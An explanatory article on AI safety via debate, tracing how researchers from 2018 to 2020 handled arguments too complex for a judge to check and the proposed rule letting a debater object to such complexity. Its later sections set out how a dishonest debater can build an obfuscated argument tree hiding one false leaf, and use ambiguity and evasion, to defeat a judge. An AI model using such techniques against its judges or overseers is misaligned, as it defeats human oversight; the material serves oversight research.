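# Letting honest debaters object that an opposing argument is too complex to check

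## What a complexity objection is and why debate might need one

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot find, or even check, by themselves. Two AI systems argue about a question before a judge, who may be a human or a weaker AI system, and the judge picks a winner. The hope is that the debater with the true answer can expose the flaws in the other's case, so that the judge reaches a correct verdict it could not have reached alone. A complexity objection is a debater's claim that the opposing argument is too complex to check, made without pointing to any particular flaw. Under one proposed rule, the judge would then decide against that argument by default.

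### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the debate method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They started from the limits of human feedback. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture, and an AI system can learn those by imitation. People can't perform some other tasks, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can still grade them. Harder tasks are beyond people's ability to demonstrate or grade. An answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, and a second AI system that points out flaws helps only if the person can tell real flaws from invented ones. That criticism may then need its own critic, and so on, and debate carries this series to its end.

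In the simplest version, both agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge, who might be told to favour whoever said the most useful true thing, reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains the other loses. Neither agent has to defend a falsehood, but for their experiments Irving and colleagues fixed the roles so that an honest debater truthfully defends the correct answer and a dishonest debater defends a wrong one.

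Training works by self-play, the technique behind the strongest Go programs. Copies of one model take both sides over many debates, and the model learns from the verdicts. Each copy faces an opponent of its own strength, so the task gets harder as the model improves. Human judges don't have to read every debate, because a second model can learn to predict their rulings. After training, the operators can skip the debate and ask for an answer, since the model has learned to give answers it could defend. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, told Filan (2021) in an interview that a single transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side raised the relevant criticisms.

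Debate relies on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treated this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others. In their small first test, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and two debaters who could see the whole image took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, 88.9% after a debate in which the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, and 74.4% after a debate in which the liar could change its answer. However, the debaters could not misreport a pixel and the game had no long arguments, so the result has little bearing on complexity.

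### How a short debate can check a huge argument

Irving and colleagues illustrated the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge has no passport and won't get one in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument to a point that the judge can settle, without listing everything else relevant to the choice, such as beaches, prices and the weather in February.

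The full argument for an answer is much larger than the part a debate examines. Decomposition divides a claim into sub-claims whose answers together settle it. Repeating this on each sub-claim, until the judge can check the resulting statements directly, produces an argument tree. Recursion means continuing the debate on one chosen sub-claim and ignoring the rest, so a debate follows a single path from the top of the tree to one of its tips. That path can be evidence about the whole tree because an opponent chose it. If the critic (the debater attacking the argument) knows of a false statement anywhere, it will steer the debate there. If the critic's best line of attack ends at a true statement, the judge has some reason to trust the statements the critic passed over.

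In competitive debating, human teams lay out their whole case in their opening speeches. A researcher who works on AI debate contrasted this with the theory of AI debate in a comment on the 2026 post *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, writing that the theory is mostly about exploring trees of arguments that are often too large to write out in full.

The clearest example in the 2018 paper is about counting primes. Suppose Alice claims to know exactly how many primes there are below 2<sup>100</sup>. That range holds more than 10<sup>30</sup> numbers, too many for any judge to test one at a time. Alice must state the count for the whole range and for its lower half, and subtracting gives the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts must be false too, and Bob names a false one. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they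 continue until, after 100 rounds, the disputed range contains one number. The judge tests whether that number is prime, which a computer can do quickly, and the result decides the debate. The judge has done only some addition and subtraction and one primality test. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob cannot win, because her counts are right whichever half he picks.

*Writeup*, an early 2020 account of OpenAI's debate experiments by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, gives a version small enough to follow by hand. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute moves to the claim that five of them are no greater than 10, when only four are, and then to the claim that two lie between 5 and 10. A judge can see that only 7 does, even without knowing how many primes there are up to 20.

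The method can handle long ranges because doubling the range adds only one round. But Bob must know, at every split, which half is false, and Barnes and colleagues described a counting debate in which he does not. The debaters can count exactly in short ranges but only estimate in long ones, although they happen to know the true total for one long range. Bob therefore knows that Alice's total for that range is wrong, but his estimates are too rough to show which half contains the error, and Alice may not know either. He has to guess at each split. If the range contains one error, each guess has an even chance of picking the correct half, so the chance that Bob picks correctly for 20 rounds in a row is about one in a million.

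In both debates, the judge sees only a total, two halves, and a choice between them. Whether a long argument can be checked depends on whether the critic can tell which half is wrong.

### What PSPACE means, and what the result assumes

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to describe which questions a judge can settle with the help of debate. They replaced the human judge with a simple program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, this judge can answer only the questions it can solve in that time. If one agent may show it a piece of evidence, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify. It can settle more questions still if an opponent may reply, and more with each further round.

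When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Prime counting is in PSPACE because a program could check every number in the range while storing little more than its place and a running count, though it might take a very long time. Finding perfect play in a board game with a limit on the number of moves is also in PSPACE.

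The proof is short because it leans on a textbook theorem, by which every PSPACE problem can take the form of a question about alternating moves:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Here q is the question, H is the judge's program and the x's are the debaters' statements. The formula is true exactly when Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on to the end, where the judge finds for her. A debate between perfect players determines whether the formula is true.

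The result assumes perfect players. Irving and colleagues gave their agents unlimited computing power, but they called the result an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later explained in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the assumption requires an honest strategy that can simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. In the prime debate, this means Bob must be able to give the exact count for any range on request.

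By December 2020, OpenAI's researchers had added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a saved copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate, and had extended the theoretical result to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE. That proof also needed debaters without computational limits. In *Debate update*, published that month, Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have only polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a far more modest class called MA. This class covers, roughly, arguments short enough for a debater to write down and for a judge to verify with some random checks. It leaves out the larger trees of arguments that gave debate much of its original appeal.

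### The argument that nobody can check

An obfuscated argument is an argument for a false conclusion that contains a flaw neither debater can locate with feasible effort, even though both may know the conclusion is false. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a claim that breaks down into sub-claims, only one of which is false, so that a critic who does not know which one can only guess. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) emphasize that the dishonest debater's strategy takes little computation, while the honest debater must solve an intractable problem to win. How often this would happen in practice is less certain. Barnes told Filan that her group had constructed such arguments about physics problems and found the threat convincing, but had not firmly established it by experiment. *Debate Helps Supervise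 Unreliable Experts* (2023), a study of free-text debates, found no significant problem with obfuscation in its setting, but left open whether harder questions would produce one.

An honest debater who meets an obfuscated argument still has something true to say, namely that there is a mistake somewhere and that nobody can find it. In a game where the critic must exhibit a flaw or lose, saying so achieves nothing. The proposed rule would make it count, in three steps:

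1. A debater raises the complexity objection, declaring that the opposing argument is too complex to check.
2. The judge assesses whether the objection is right. Going through the argument step by step is no way to do this, since the judge lacks the means, so the judge needs some other evidence about whether a competent critic could have found a flaw.
3. If the judge upholds the objection, a default verdict applies: the argument fails, although nobody has shown a flaw in it.

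The rule shifts the burden of proof, which is the duty to show something or lose. Ordinarily the critic has this burden. Once the judge upholds a complexity objection, the arguer, the debater who made the argument, must show that it can be checked. A default verdict against the arguer does not mean the conclusion is false, since a correct answer may have a bad argument behind it, or a good one that nobody present can verify. In a zero-sum game the arguer still loses, and the training signal does not record why.

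A judge applying the rule can err by overruling a justified objection and accepting a flawed argument, or by upholding an unjustified one and rejecting a sound argument. Theorists say a debate has soundness if it is safe from accepting false claims, and completeness if an honest debater with a correct claim can always win. Either property is easy to secure alone, but a judge who never upholds the objection lets obfuscated arguments through, while one who always upholds it lets a dishonest debater defeat any long and correct argument with one sentence, which limits debate to arguments the judge could have checked anyway. The rule therefore depends on the middle step, where the judge assesses the objection, and a dishonest debater can object in the same words as an honest one. Barnes and colleagues had already met a smaller version of this problem with ambiguous language. They could not tell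 judges to rule against anyone who used it, because honest debaters inevitably do too.

Calling such debates a draw would not solve the problem. Barnes told Filan that a dishonest debater who can force draws is as worrying as one who can win, since a method that keeps ending in draws is unusable. Barnes and colleagues reasoned that the judge can make some mistakes and honesty will still be the best strategy, as long as the judge prefers it more than half the time against every dishonest strategy. That condition is demanding because self-play rewards a model for finding whichever kind of objection or argument the judge handles worst.

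### Where the rule comes from

The rule appears to have no founding paper. Its parts come from several sources, some of them written to argue for something else. Irving and colleagues described an early form of the objection, in which an agent could claim that a question was too hard to resolve if it could justify the claim. Barnes and Christiano came closest to describing how to assess the objection. They wrote that judges could spot and discredit obfuscated arguments if such arguments were distinctive in some way, but they saw no obvious way to do this. A reader commenting under their post proposed that the honest debater open a new debate about whether the opposing argument is obfuscated. The person who replied agreed that this was the obvious next step, but pointed out that an expert's suspicion may rest on a feel for the subject, built up over many problems, that the expert cannot justify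 to a layperson.

The default verdict has the least precedent. In early 2020 Barnes and colleagues used the opposite default, presuming an argument correct if the opponent could exhibit no flaw. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* allowed for a more cautious judge, who in the worst case decides only when one side has given positive proof. It acknowledged that this gives up some of the power of the 2018 design, where a failure to refute could itself serve as proof. The speaker in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* likewise wanted judges to resolve a debate with high confidence only when they had a fully satisfactory reason to believe the answer they chose. When proof is missing, such judges withhold a confident decision rather than award the win to the debater who objected that the argument was too complex.

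## 2018 to early 2020: opposite rules for arguments that could not be resolved

Some questions will be too hard for debate, either because the debaters don't know the answer or because settling it would take more steps than the debate allows. Irving and colleagues worried that a debate on such a question would still produce a winner, and that nobody could tell a misleading answer from a true one. They therefore wanted the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues for that admission. In OpenAI's human debates of 2019, which had no such rule, an argument stood if the opponent could not find a flaw in it.

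### Pleading ignorance

A plea of ignorance needs a condition because otherwise a debater could win any debate by saying that nobody knows. In the vacation debate, Alice could plead that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare with any confidence. To defeat her, Bob must name an advantage of Bali. Alice must then name an advantage of Alaska that the judge finds impossible to weigh against it, and she loses if she cannot.

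Irving and colleagues gave a more exact test for games that vary in length. Suppose the debate is about who wins from a certain position with best play, and it allows 100 moves. Alice, who has the losing side, says the game will take too long to resolve in 100 moves. The debaters then play from that position, with Bob trying to win as fast as he can and Alice trying to delay her defeat. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that a quick win existed, and Alice's claim fails. If she is still playing when the moves run out, her claim succeeds.

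The judge only has to know the rules and count the moves, without understanding the position. Each debater also has a burden of proof, since Alice must hold out and Bob must win.

Alice can't succeed just by pointing out that very long games are possible. Professional games of Go rarely last more than 400 moves, although people have constructed artificial ones that last more than 10<sup>47</sup>. Those artificial games don't affect who wins with best play, so they don't excuse a failure to answer.

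### Two small games

Two diagrams in the 2018 paper show the difference between long lines of play that matter and long lines that don't. In each, two players called Max and Min want a high and a low final score, respectively. Max moves first, left or right, and Min replies. On one branch Max then moves again, for a total of three moves. The debaters argue about whether the score with best play is at most 4, but their debate has room for only two moves.

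| | If Max goes left, Min chooses | If Max goes right, Min chooses |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 7 or 2 | 4, or a branch where Max then picks 5 or 1 |
| Second game | 7 or 2 | 10, or a branch where Max then picks 5 or 1 |

A plea of ignorance fails in the first game because Min can show within two moves that the score is at most 4. Min answers a move to the left with 2 and a move to the right with 4, and never has to enter the longer branch.

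The plea succeeds in the second game, which has a 10 in place of the 4. Max goes right. Min can then accept the 10, which is well above 4, or enter the longer branch, where the debate stops before Max's last move. Neither choice shows that the score is at most 4. With one more move Max would take the 5, so the claim is false.

But a plea can also succeed against a true claim. Suppose the last two scores in the second game were 3 and 1. Best play would then end in a score of 3, so the claim that the score is at most 4 would be true. The two-move debate would still stop in the same place, and the plea would still succeed. A successful plea therefore shows that the debate was too short, but not whether the claim is true.

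### What the test needs from Bob

The test treats a quick win that Bob fails to find as one that doesn't exist. The theoretical result gives Bob unlimited computing power, so he would never miss a win, but a real Bob might. Alice could then survive for 100 moves in a position where a better player would have beaten her in 30, and the judge would uphold a plea that should have failed.

In 1978, for example, the grandmaster Walter Browne played king and queen against the king and rook of Belle, a computer that could look up the best defence in a complete analysis of the ending. With perfect play, Browne could have captured the rook or given checkmate within 31 moves. After 45 moves he realised that he would not manage it within the 50 that the rules allowed. He studied the ending, tried again later that month from a different position, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. After the first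 game, a judge applying the test with a limit of 50 moves would have decided that the position took too long to resolve.

Belle had the full analysis that Browne lacked, whereas debate training sets copies of the same model against each other. That makes the contest fairer, but winning quickly may still be harder or easier than delaying. If Alice defends badly, for example, Bob wins in time and the judge rejects a plea that a stronger defender could have sustained.

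Irving and colleagues warned that debate is useless if the best strategy is to argue that nobody can ever know anything for certain. They thought designers could measure this failure only in part. Designers would notice if Alice pleaded ignorance so often that debate stopped producing answers, but they might not notice if she gave confident answers when she should have pleaded ignorance and Bob couldn't win by pointing this out. They also couldn't tell from a count of pleas how many had succeeded only because Bob missed something.

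A toy model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* by Kovařík and Carey (2019) implies that the plea can even beat a debater who knows the answer. In the model, each debater reveals one true fact per round, and the judge updates its estimate correctly after each fact. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins. Kovařík and Carey proved that the debate favours the true answer if it has at least as many rounds as there are facts the answer depends on, because either debater can then reveal all of those facts alone.

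With fewer rounds, a debater may be able to win by stalling. If the question is whether ten hidden coins show an even number of heads, an honest debater can reveal every coin in ten rounds, but only nine of them in nine rounds. The opponent can spend its turns on irrelevant facts. The judge's estimate is still 50% at the end, because the last coin could make the number of heads even or odd. Under the model's scoring rule, an opponent who answered "50%" beats the honest debater who gave the right answer.

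Kovařík and Carey's debaters can only reveal single facts, which makes the limit on length look harsher than it would be in the kind of debate Irving and colleagues had in mind. In the prime-counting debate, Alice can state a total for a huge range and challenge Bob to find the half that is wrong. Kovařík and Carey also mentioned a possible extension in which the judge may ignore a suspicious or uninformative debate. Such a judge wouldn't have to award a win to whoever stalled.

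### The question or the argument

In her plea, Alice says that no debate of the permitted length can settle the question. A complexity objection is only about the opponent's argument, and the debater who raises it may be certain of the right answer and have a short proof of it. A successful plea leaves the question open, but if the judge upholds a complexity objection under the proposed rule, the opponent's argument fails and the objector wins.

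In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the instructions forbid the AI debaters to concede or abandon their assigned statement. A debater under that instruction could hardly plead that nobody can know which statement is correct, but it could still say that the opposing argument was too complex to check.

The 100-move test detects debates that run out of time, so it doesn't work for complexity objections. A debate about an obfuscated argument can end on time, at a true statement that the judge can check, even though the argument has an error somewhere else. A critic who had claimed that the debate would take too long would then lose, because it ended on time.

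### How the 2019 debates worked

Barnes and colleagues spent the second half of 2019 running debates in which people played the debaters and the judge. They started with loosely structured debates, made up of free-text statements of up to 350 characters. They planned to collect judgements from online workers, but the workers hurried. The debates remained unreliable even when smart, motivated judges could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task.

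Much of the trouble came from evasion. In one debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same after the ice melted if its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked for clarification, and added a new question. Judges struggled to track which points the debaters had answered. Dishonest debaters also did well when they were the first to propose how to break down the problem, because they could then make a series of true statements within a misleading framework.

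The researchers wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have a systematic advantage rather than a small statistical edge. Their questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a careful grasp of concepts and little calculation. In one, the reader has to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The debaters could answer their favourite questions confidently, but the questions still confused the judges.

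By the end of the year, the researchers had settled on a more rigid format:

1. Both debaters present an argument at the same time. Each argument has two to four claims and, together with the statement it supports, must fit into 250 characters.
2. Each debater may object to claims in the other's argument, or to the way the argument fits together.
3. A debater who faces an objection concedes it or challenges it. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
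4. The debate continues on one of the challenged objections and ignores the rest. Whoever wins the new round wins the whole debate.
5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge arbitrates. The judge decides whether the disputed claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection added or without it.

The rules did not say how to choose the objection in the fourth step, so, to be conservative, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose it. They also told the judge that exactly one debater was trying to be as helpful as possible and to make only true claims. The rules included no move for admitting ignorance.

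The 90% figure was a goal, not a result. Barnes and colleagues called these rules the most promising they had found, but they were still finding easy ways to make the debates fail.

### Why unrefuted arguments stood

The idea behind the 2019 default was already present in 2018. Irving and colleagues described a game in which two debaters see a picture that the judge can't see, and each debater may reveal one pixel. If Alice claims that a pixel is a certain colour and Bob doesn't reveal that pixel to disprove her, he has in effect admitted that she is telling the truth.

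Debate with recursion needs some default of this kind. At the end of the prime-counting debate, the judge has checked whether one number is prime. This is almost no evidence about the total for a range of 10<sup>30</sup> numbers unless the judge also gives Alice credit for the counts that Bob chose not to challenge. Without that credit, Alice would have little reason to break up her total, because each new figure would only give Bob something else to challenge.

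It is harder to say how much credit a conceded objection deserves. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that they would probably have accepted any conceded objection if the debaters had argued about it, and that no other claim was open to an obvious objection they would have accepted. The researchers were "pretty sure" that this was wrong, because debaters have tactical reasons to object and to concede. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection that gives it a better chance. If the honest debater would then have a 90% chance of winning after conceding a bad objection, but only an 85% chance after disputing it, it should concede, even though the objection would probably have failed.

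By default, competitive debating penalises a team for every opposing argument it leaves unanswered. Irving and colleagues rejected this stricter rule for AI debate. They held that exposing a flaw in one argument should be enough to win, even if the opponent gave several, because this allows a single line of dispute to represent a large argument tree. They saw a difficulty with cases that combine many weak pieces of evidence, where one bad piece shouldn't discredit the rest. They suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that a critic can attack a weak point only if the arguer has overstated it.

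*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a study of overconfidence, later applied the stricter default to debates between AI models. Debaters had to address every major opposing argument, and "dropped arguments are considered conceded". This rule gives a debater a reason to make more arguments than the opponent has room to answer. The study did not set out to test whether the rule helps the truth win.

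### Arguments too big for either debater

The 2019 default let obfuscated arguments stand, a weakness that Barnes and colleagues called the long computation problem. They ran into it when Barnes was playing both debaters in a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes. She knew that the distances had to be equal if no energy was lost to friction or anything else, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Any good argument for unequal distances would therefore have to involve energy loss, but the dishonest argument relied on Bernoulli's principle, which applies when no energy is lost. The principle says that the pressure in a fluid at constant height is lower where the fluid moves faster, which seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt water further. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure that the argument was wrong, but she couldn't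 point to a mistake in it.

Barnes and colleagues discussed one remedy, which was to hope that the honest debater would win anyway because the point about perpetual motion is simpler and more compelling, but they set it aside and offered no other. They wanted a judge to settle the debate on one very small claim instead of weighing two large arguments against each other, because they thought the first task was more likely to remain possible in subjects the judge doesn't understand.

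Preferring the simpler argument could also have misled the judge. If friction had made a large difference in the real pipes, the simple argument would have supported the wrong answer, and the honest debater would have needed the complicated one.

In another example from their write-up, the honest debater has a good argument but can still lose. The question is whether any string of binary digits meets a certain condition. The honest debater can prove that at least one does, but neither debater knows which. Such proofs are common. For example, a city with more inhabitants than a head can have hairs must contain two people with the same number of hairs, though nobody could say who they are. The dishonest debater claims that no string meets the condition, because none beginning with 0 does and none beginning with 1 does either. At least one of these statements is false, but the honest debater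 has to guess which. If only one string of 30 digits meets the condition, the chance of guessing every digit correctly is about one in a billion.

The honest debater would prefer to argue about its own proof, which may be short. But under the 2019 rules, the dishonest debater chose which objection to pursue, so it could keep the debate focused on its own enormous argument.

Barnes and colleagues also worked out how a dishonest debater can hide a lie in the counting debate that relies on estimates for long ranges. Suppose the true count for a long range is *y*, and the dishonest debater claims *y* + *k*. It estimates the counts for the two halves as *a* and *b*, and calculates how far they fall short of its claim:

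*d* = (*y* + *k*) − (*a* + *b*)

On average, *d* equals *k*. The debater adds half of *d* to each estimate, so the two figures add up to the false total and each is too high by about *k*/2. It does the same at each later split, so after *r* splits the average excess is *k*/2<sup>*r*</sup>. If the original total was 8 too high and the range is 1,024 times as long as the longest one the debaters can count exactly, they reach a countable range after ten splits, when the average excess is less than 0.01. If the estimates are good, the figure for that range is almost certainly correct, and the judge who checks it will find nothing wrong.

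More errors would make the lie easier to catch, but each random choice eliminates about half of the remaining errors from the search. The critic will probably miss them all if the number of splits is much larger than log<sub>2</sub> of the number of errors. For eight errors, this logarithm is three, far below the ten splits in this example.

Barnes and colleagues were inconsistent about who wins such a debate. In one passage the default applies and the large argument stands, but in others the dishonest debater "can force a draw". This may be because both debaters present a case, so the judge can end up with two arguments for opposite conclusions and no exposed flaw in either. A rule that unrefuted arguments are correct then supports both.

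### The same problem with ambiguity

The researchers had already considered whether to ban ambiguous statements, and had seen why a simple ban would fail. Telling judges to rule against any argument that is too big to check would be the same kind of fix.

The word "between" is ambiguous in the example of counting primes up to 20. The dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, arguing that three are no greater than 5 and two lie "between 5 and 10". The first three are 2, 3 and 5, and the other two can only be 5 and 7, so the debater has counted 5 twice. The dishonest debater can say that "between" includes 5 if the honest debater attacks the count of two, and that it excludes 5 if the honest debater attacks the addition.

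In one of the physics debates, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and the water spills over. The displacement of the remaining ice does increase, but the displacement of the whole iceberg, including the air, does not, and the argument relies on both meanings of "displacement". The honest debater could try to explain this, but explanations within the character limit did not work reliably.

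A ban on ambiguous statements would have hurt honest debaters too, because nobody can define every term in 250 characters for a judge who is new to the concepts. Debate also takes a small piece out of a large argument, and that piece loses some of the context that made it clear. A ban on long arguments would also hurt honest debaters when the correct answer needs a long argument.

Cross-examination was the remedy for ambiguity. The honest debater asks an earlier copy of its opponent whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the honest debater will attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If it says no, the claim about two primes is false, because only 7 qualifies. If it says yes, the addition is wrong. The honest debater may ask the question several times, and if the copies disagree, it can show the judge the contradiction. A debater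 who refuses to commit to a claim should find it hard to use that claim later.

Under this remedy, debaters can still make ambiguous statements, but a dishonest debater who exploits one ends up with a false claim or a contradiction that the judge can recognise. A fair rule about complexity would similarly need to let the judge tell a flawed long argument from a sound one.

Cross-examination only brings out what the opponent knows, so it can't locate the flaw when a dishonest debater has made up an argument too big for either side to understand. Questioning a copy of that debater doesn't help, because the copy doesn't know where the flaw is either. By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano were considering whether debate would have to rely on a restricted class of arguments, in which debaters can reliably find the flaws.

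## December 2020: why the judge cannot tell a sound long argument from a flawed one

During 2020, the OpenAI researchers fixed most of the weaknesses they had found in their debate rules, but not the problem of arguments too big for either debater to check. Irving and others had warned years earlier that the best play in a debate might take more computation than the debaters have. Barnes and Christiano added that dishonest debaters could often create this situation deliberately, in ordinary language, and that the judge would see little difference between this and honest play.

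The judge has to tell two cases apart. In the first, the argument is obfuscated, and the honest critic can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. In the second, both debaters know the conclusion is true, but the argument is long and a few errors would ruin it. The dishonest critic claims that such errors exist but says it can't find them.

Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says an error is unlikely, and another who says an error is likely. Checking a single step barely helps, because every step of a sound argument is correct and so is almost every step of a flawed one.

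### Building an argument with one hidden error

Barnes and Christiano showed in formal logic how a debater can hide an error without knowing where it is. Let F be a false claim. The dishonest debater picks another statement, A, which both debaters think has a 50% chance of being true, and argues:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

The arrow means "if A, then F", which is false only when A is true and F is false. The two statements together prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is wrong, the second if A is true or the first if A is false. A critic who is certain that F is false still doesn't know which one to attack.

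The debater then defends each statement with the help of a new unknown. For the first, it picks a statement B, again with a 50% chance of being true:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

The last line looks odd, but it is logically equivalent to "if B is false, then A is true". The debater is arguing by cases, saying that A holds if B is true and also holds if B is false. It defends the second statement in the same way, with a third unknown, C:

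- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

These four statements are the leaves of the argument tree, the points where it stops branching. Exactly one leaf is false, and which one depends on facts that neither debater knows:

| A | The other unknown | The false leaf |
|---|---|---|
| True | C is true | 2.1 |
| True | C is false | 2.2 |
| False | B is true | 1.1 |
| False | B is false | 1.2 |

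In the third row, B is true and A is false, so "if B, then A" is false. The other case, in which B is false, doesn't arise, so 1.2 is true. Both leaves on the other side are also true, because "if A, then F" is true whenever A is false. If the three unknowns are independent, each leaf has a 25% chance of being the false one.

The debater argues by cases because the simpler defense of A, using "B" and "if B, then A", could add a second error for the critic to find, since B could be false even if A were true. In an argument by cases, a true statement always splits into two true statements, and a false one splits into one true and one false. If A is false, the tree therefore has a single false leaf however often the debater repeats the process. After ten levels, 1,023 of the 1,024 leaves are true. To trace the error to the false leaf, the critic would have to know whether ten statements are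 true, and the debater chose those statements because nobody knew.

Real arguments don't take the form of the iceberg example, so Barnes and Christiano also sketched a method for ordinary subjects. The debater starts with the answer it must defend, true or not, and looks for a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim has to be substantial enough that wrongly assuming it would help support the answer, and it has to sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater asserts the sub-claim, argues that it implies the answer, and then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected many false assumptions, from which it can easily defend a false conclusion.

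### The physics arguments

The researchers wrote out dishonest argument trees for three physics puzzles, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the errors except to look at every node (statement) in the tree. At the early splits, they couldn't tell which half contained the mistake. They thought they could have built such a tree for every physics question they had been studying.

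A commenter on the post pointed out that the honest debater in the ball puzzle had doubted each part of the argument equally, like someone who knew nothing about the subject except that the conclusion was false. The commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaw. Barnes replied that nobody had tested this systematically, and that machine learning models might be better than people at building such arguments. The evidence that the errors were hard to find was therefore mostly the researchers' own difficulty in finding them.

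Honest arguments about the same subjects were also large. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two of them for comparison. One already had about 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. The other, an argument about three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf on only one branch. It also had a weak node. If a critic had found it, the honest debater would probably have lost despite defending a correct answer. To repair the node, the debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg: gravity, buoyancy in water and buoyancy in air.

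In the tree with about 30 nodes, the debaters hardly disagreed about the leaves. At their furthest apart, one gave a probability of about 100% and the other gave 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask. A judge who was 97% sure of a true statement would be closer to 96% than to 100%.

Gaps this small matter because a long argument multiplies them. If a critic gives each of 30 independent steps a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 29%. The judge's own mistakes add up too. A judge who wrongly rejects one true step in every 100 would find about ten imaginary errors in a sound argument of 1,000 steps. (Both calculations are simple arithmetic, not experimental results.)

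### RSA-2048, where both sides can object

The RSA-2048 example best shows how a complexity objection can help or hurt the honest debater. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two very large primes, and the debaters must say whether it has any prime factors other than itself. Finding the factors is extremely hard, but the honest debater can instead run a test that detects composite numbers (numbers with smaller prime factors) without revealing the factors. It then has to prove that the test works. In outline, its argument is that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma guarantees the test's results.

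The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these statements is false. The honest debater may know where to object at first, because one factor must be below the square root of RSA-2048 and the other above it. But then the debater needs to know which part of the range below the square root contains the smaller factor. Halving that range down to a single number takes about 1,000 rounds. A debater who could reliably choose the correct half would be able to factor RSA-2048.

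So the honest debater raises a complexity objection, saying that this argument contains an error that is too hard to find. The dishonest debater can raise the same objection to the proof about the test. Both arguments fail if the judge upholds every such objection, and both survive, despite their opposite conclusions, if the judge insists on seeing the error.

Continuing the debate doesn't help the judge tell the two arguments apart. In both, the debaters eventually reach a statement that one calls true and the other calls very probably true. That statement is always true in the honest argument, and it is also true in the dishonest one unless the debate happens to reach a factor, which is rare.

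Barnes and Christiano nevertheless didn't expect this example to cause trouble. The honest debater might persuade the judge that finding a mistake in the proof is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. If the dishonest debater has looked for a mistake and can't show one, there probably isn't one. The honest debater's failure to produce a factor means very little by comparison. Barnes made the same point to Filan, adding that the proof wouldn't be very long. A reader asked why the judge couldn't check all of the honest debater's steps, and a patient judge probably could if the proof were of moderate length.

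To assess a complexity objection, the judge needs some idea of how likely a competent critic would be to find an error if there were one. People can misjudge this even in mathematics. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. The theorem turned out to be true, so a judge who had ruled against Kempe's proof would have been right to do so, but could have wrongly concluded that the theorem was false.

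In the physics debates, the honest and dishonest arguments make similar claims about forces and water levels, and a judge who is new to the subject doesn't know how hard it should be to find a mistake in either. The honest debater may be unable to help, either because a critic really would miss any mistakes in its argument, or because a critic would find them but the debater doesn't know this, or knows it only from having seen many similar problems.

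The judge's background matters too. Barnes told Filan that she might find a dishonest argument about mechanics suspicious, because arguments from energy are generally simpler than arguments from forces. She said she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like in quantum physics.

### What the judge can learn from an objection

An objection is evidence of an error only if critics raise it more often against flawed arguments than against sound ones. Suppose a judge sees 100 long arguments, half of them flawed. If critics object to all 50 flawed arguments but to only ten of the sound ones, 50 of the 60 objections are justified, and an objection raises the chance of an error from 50% to 83%. If they object to all 100, the chance stays at 50%. (This is arithmetic with invented numbers.)

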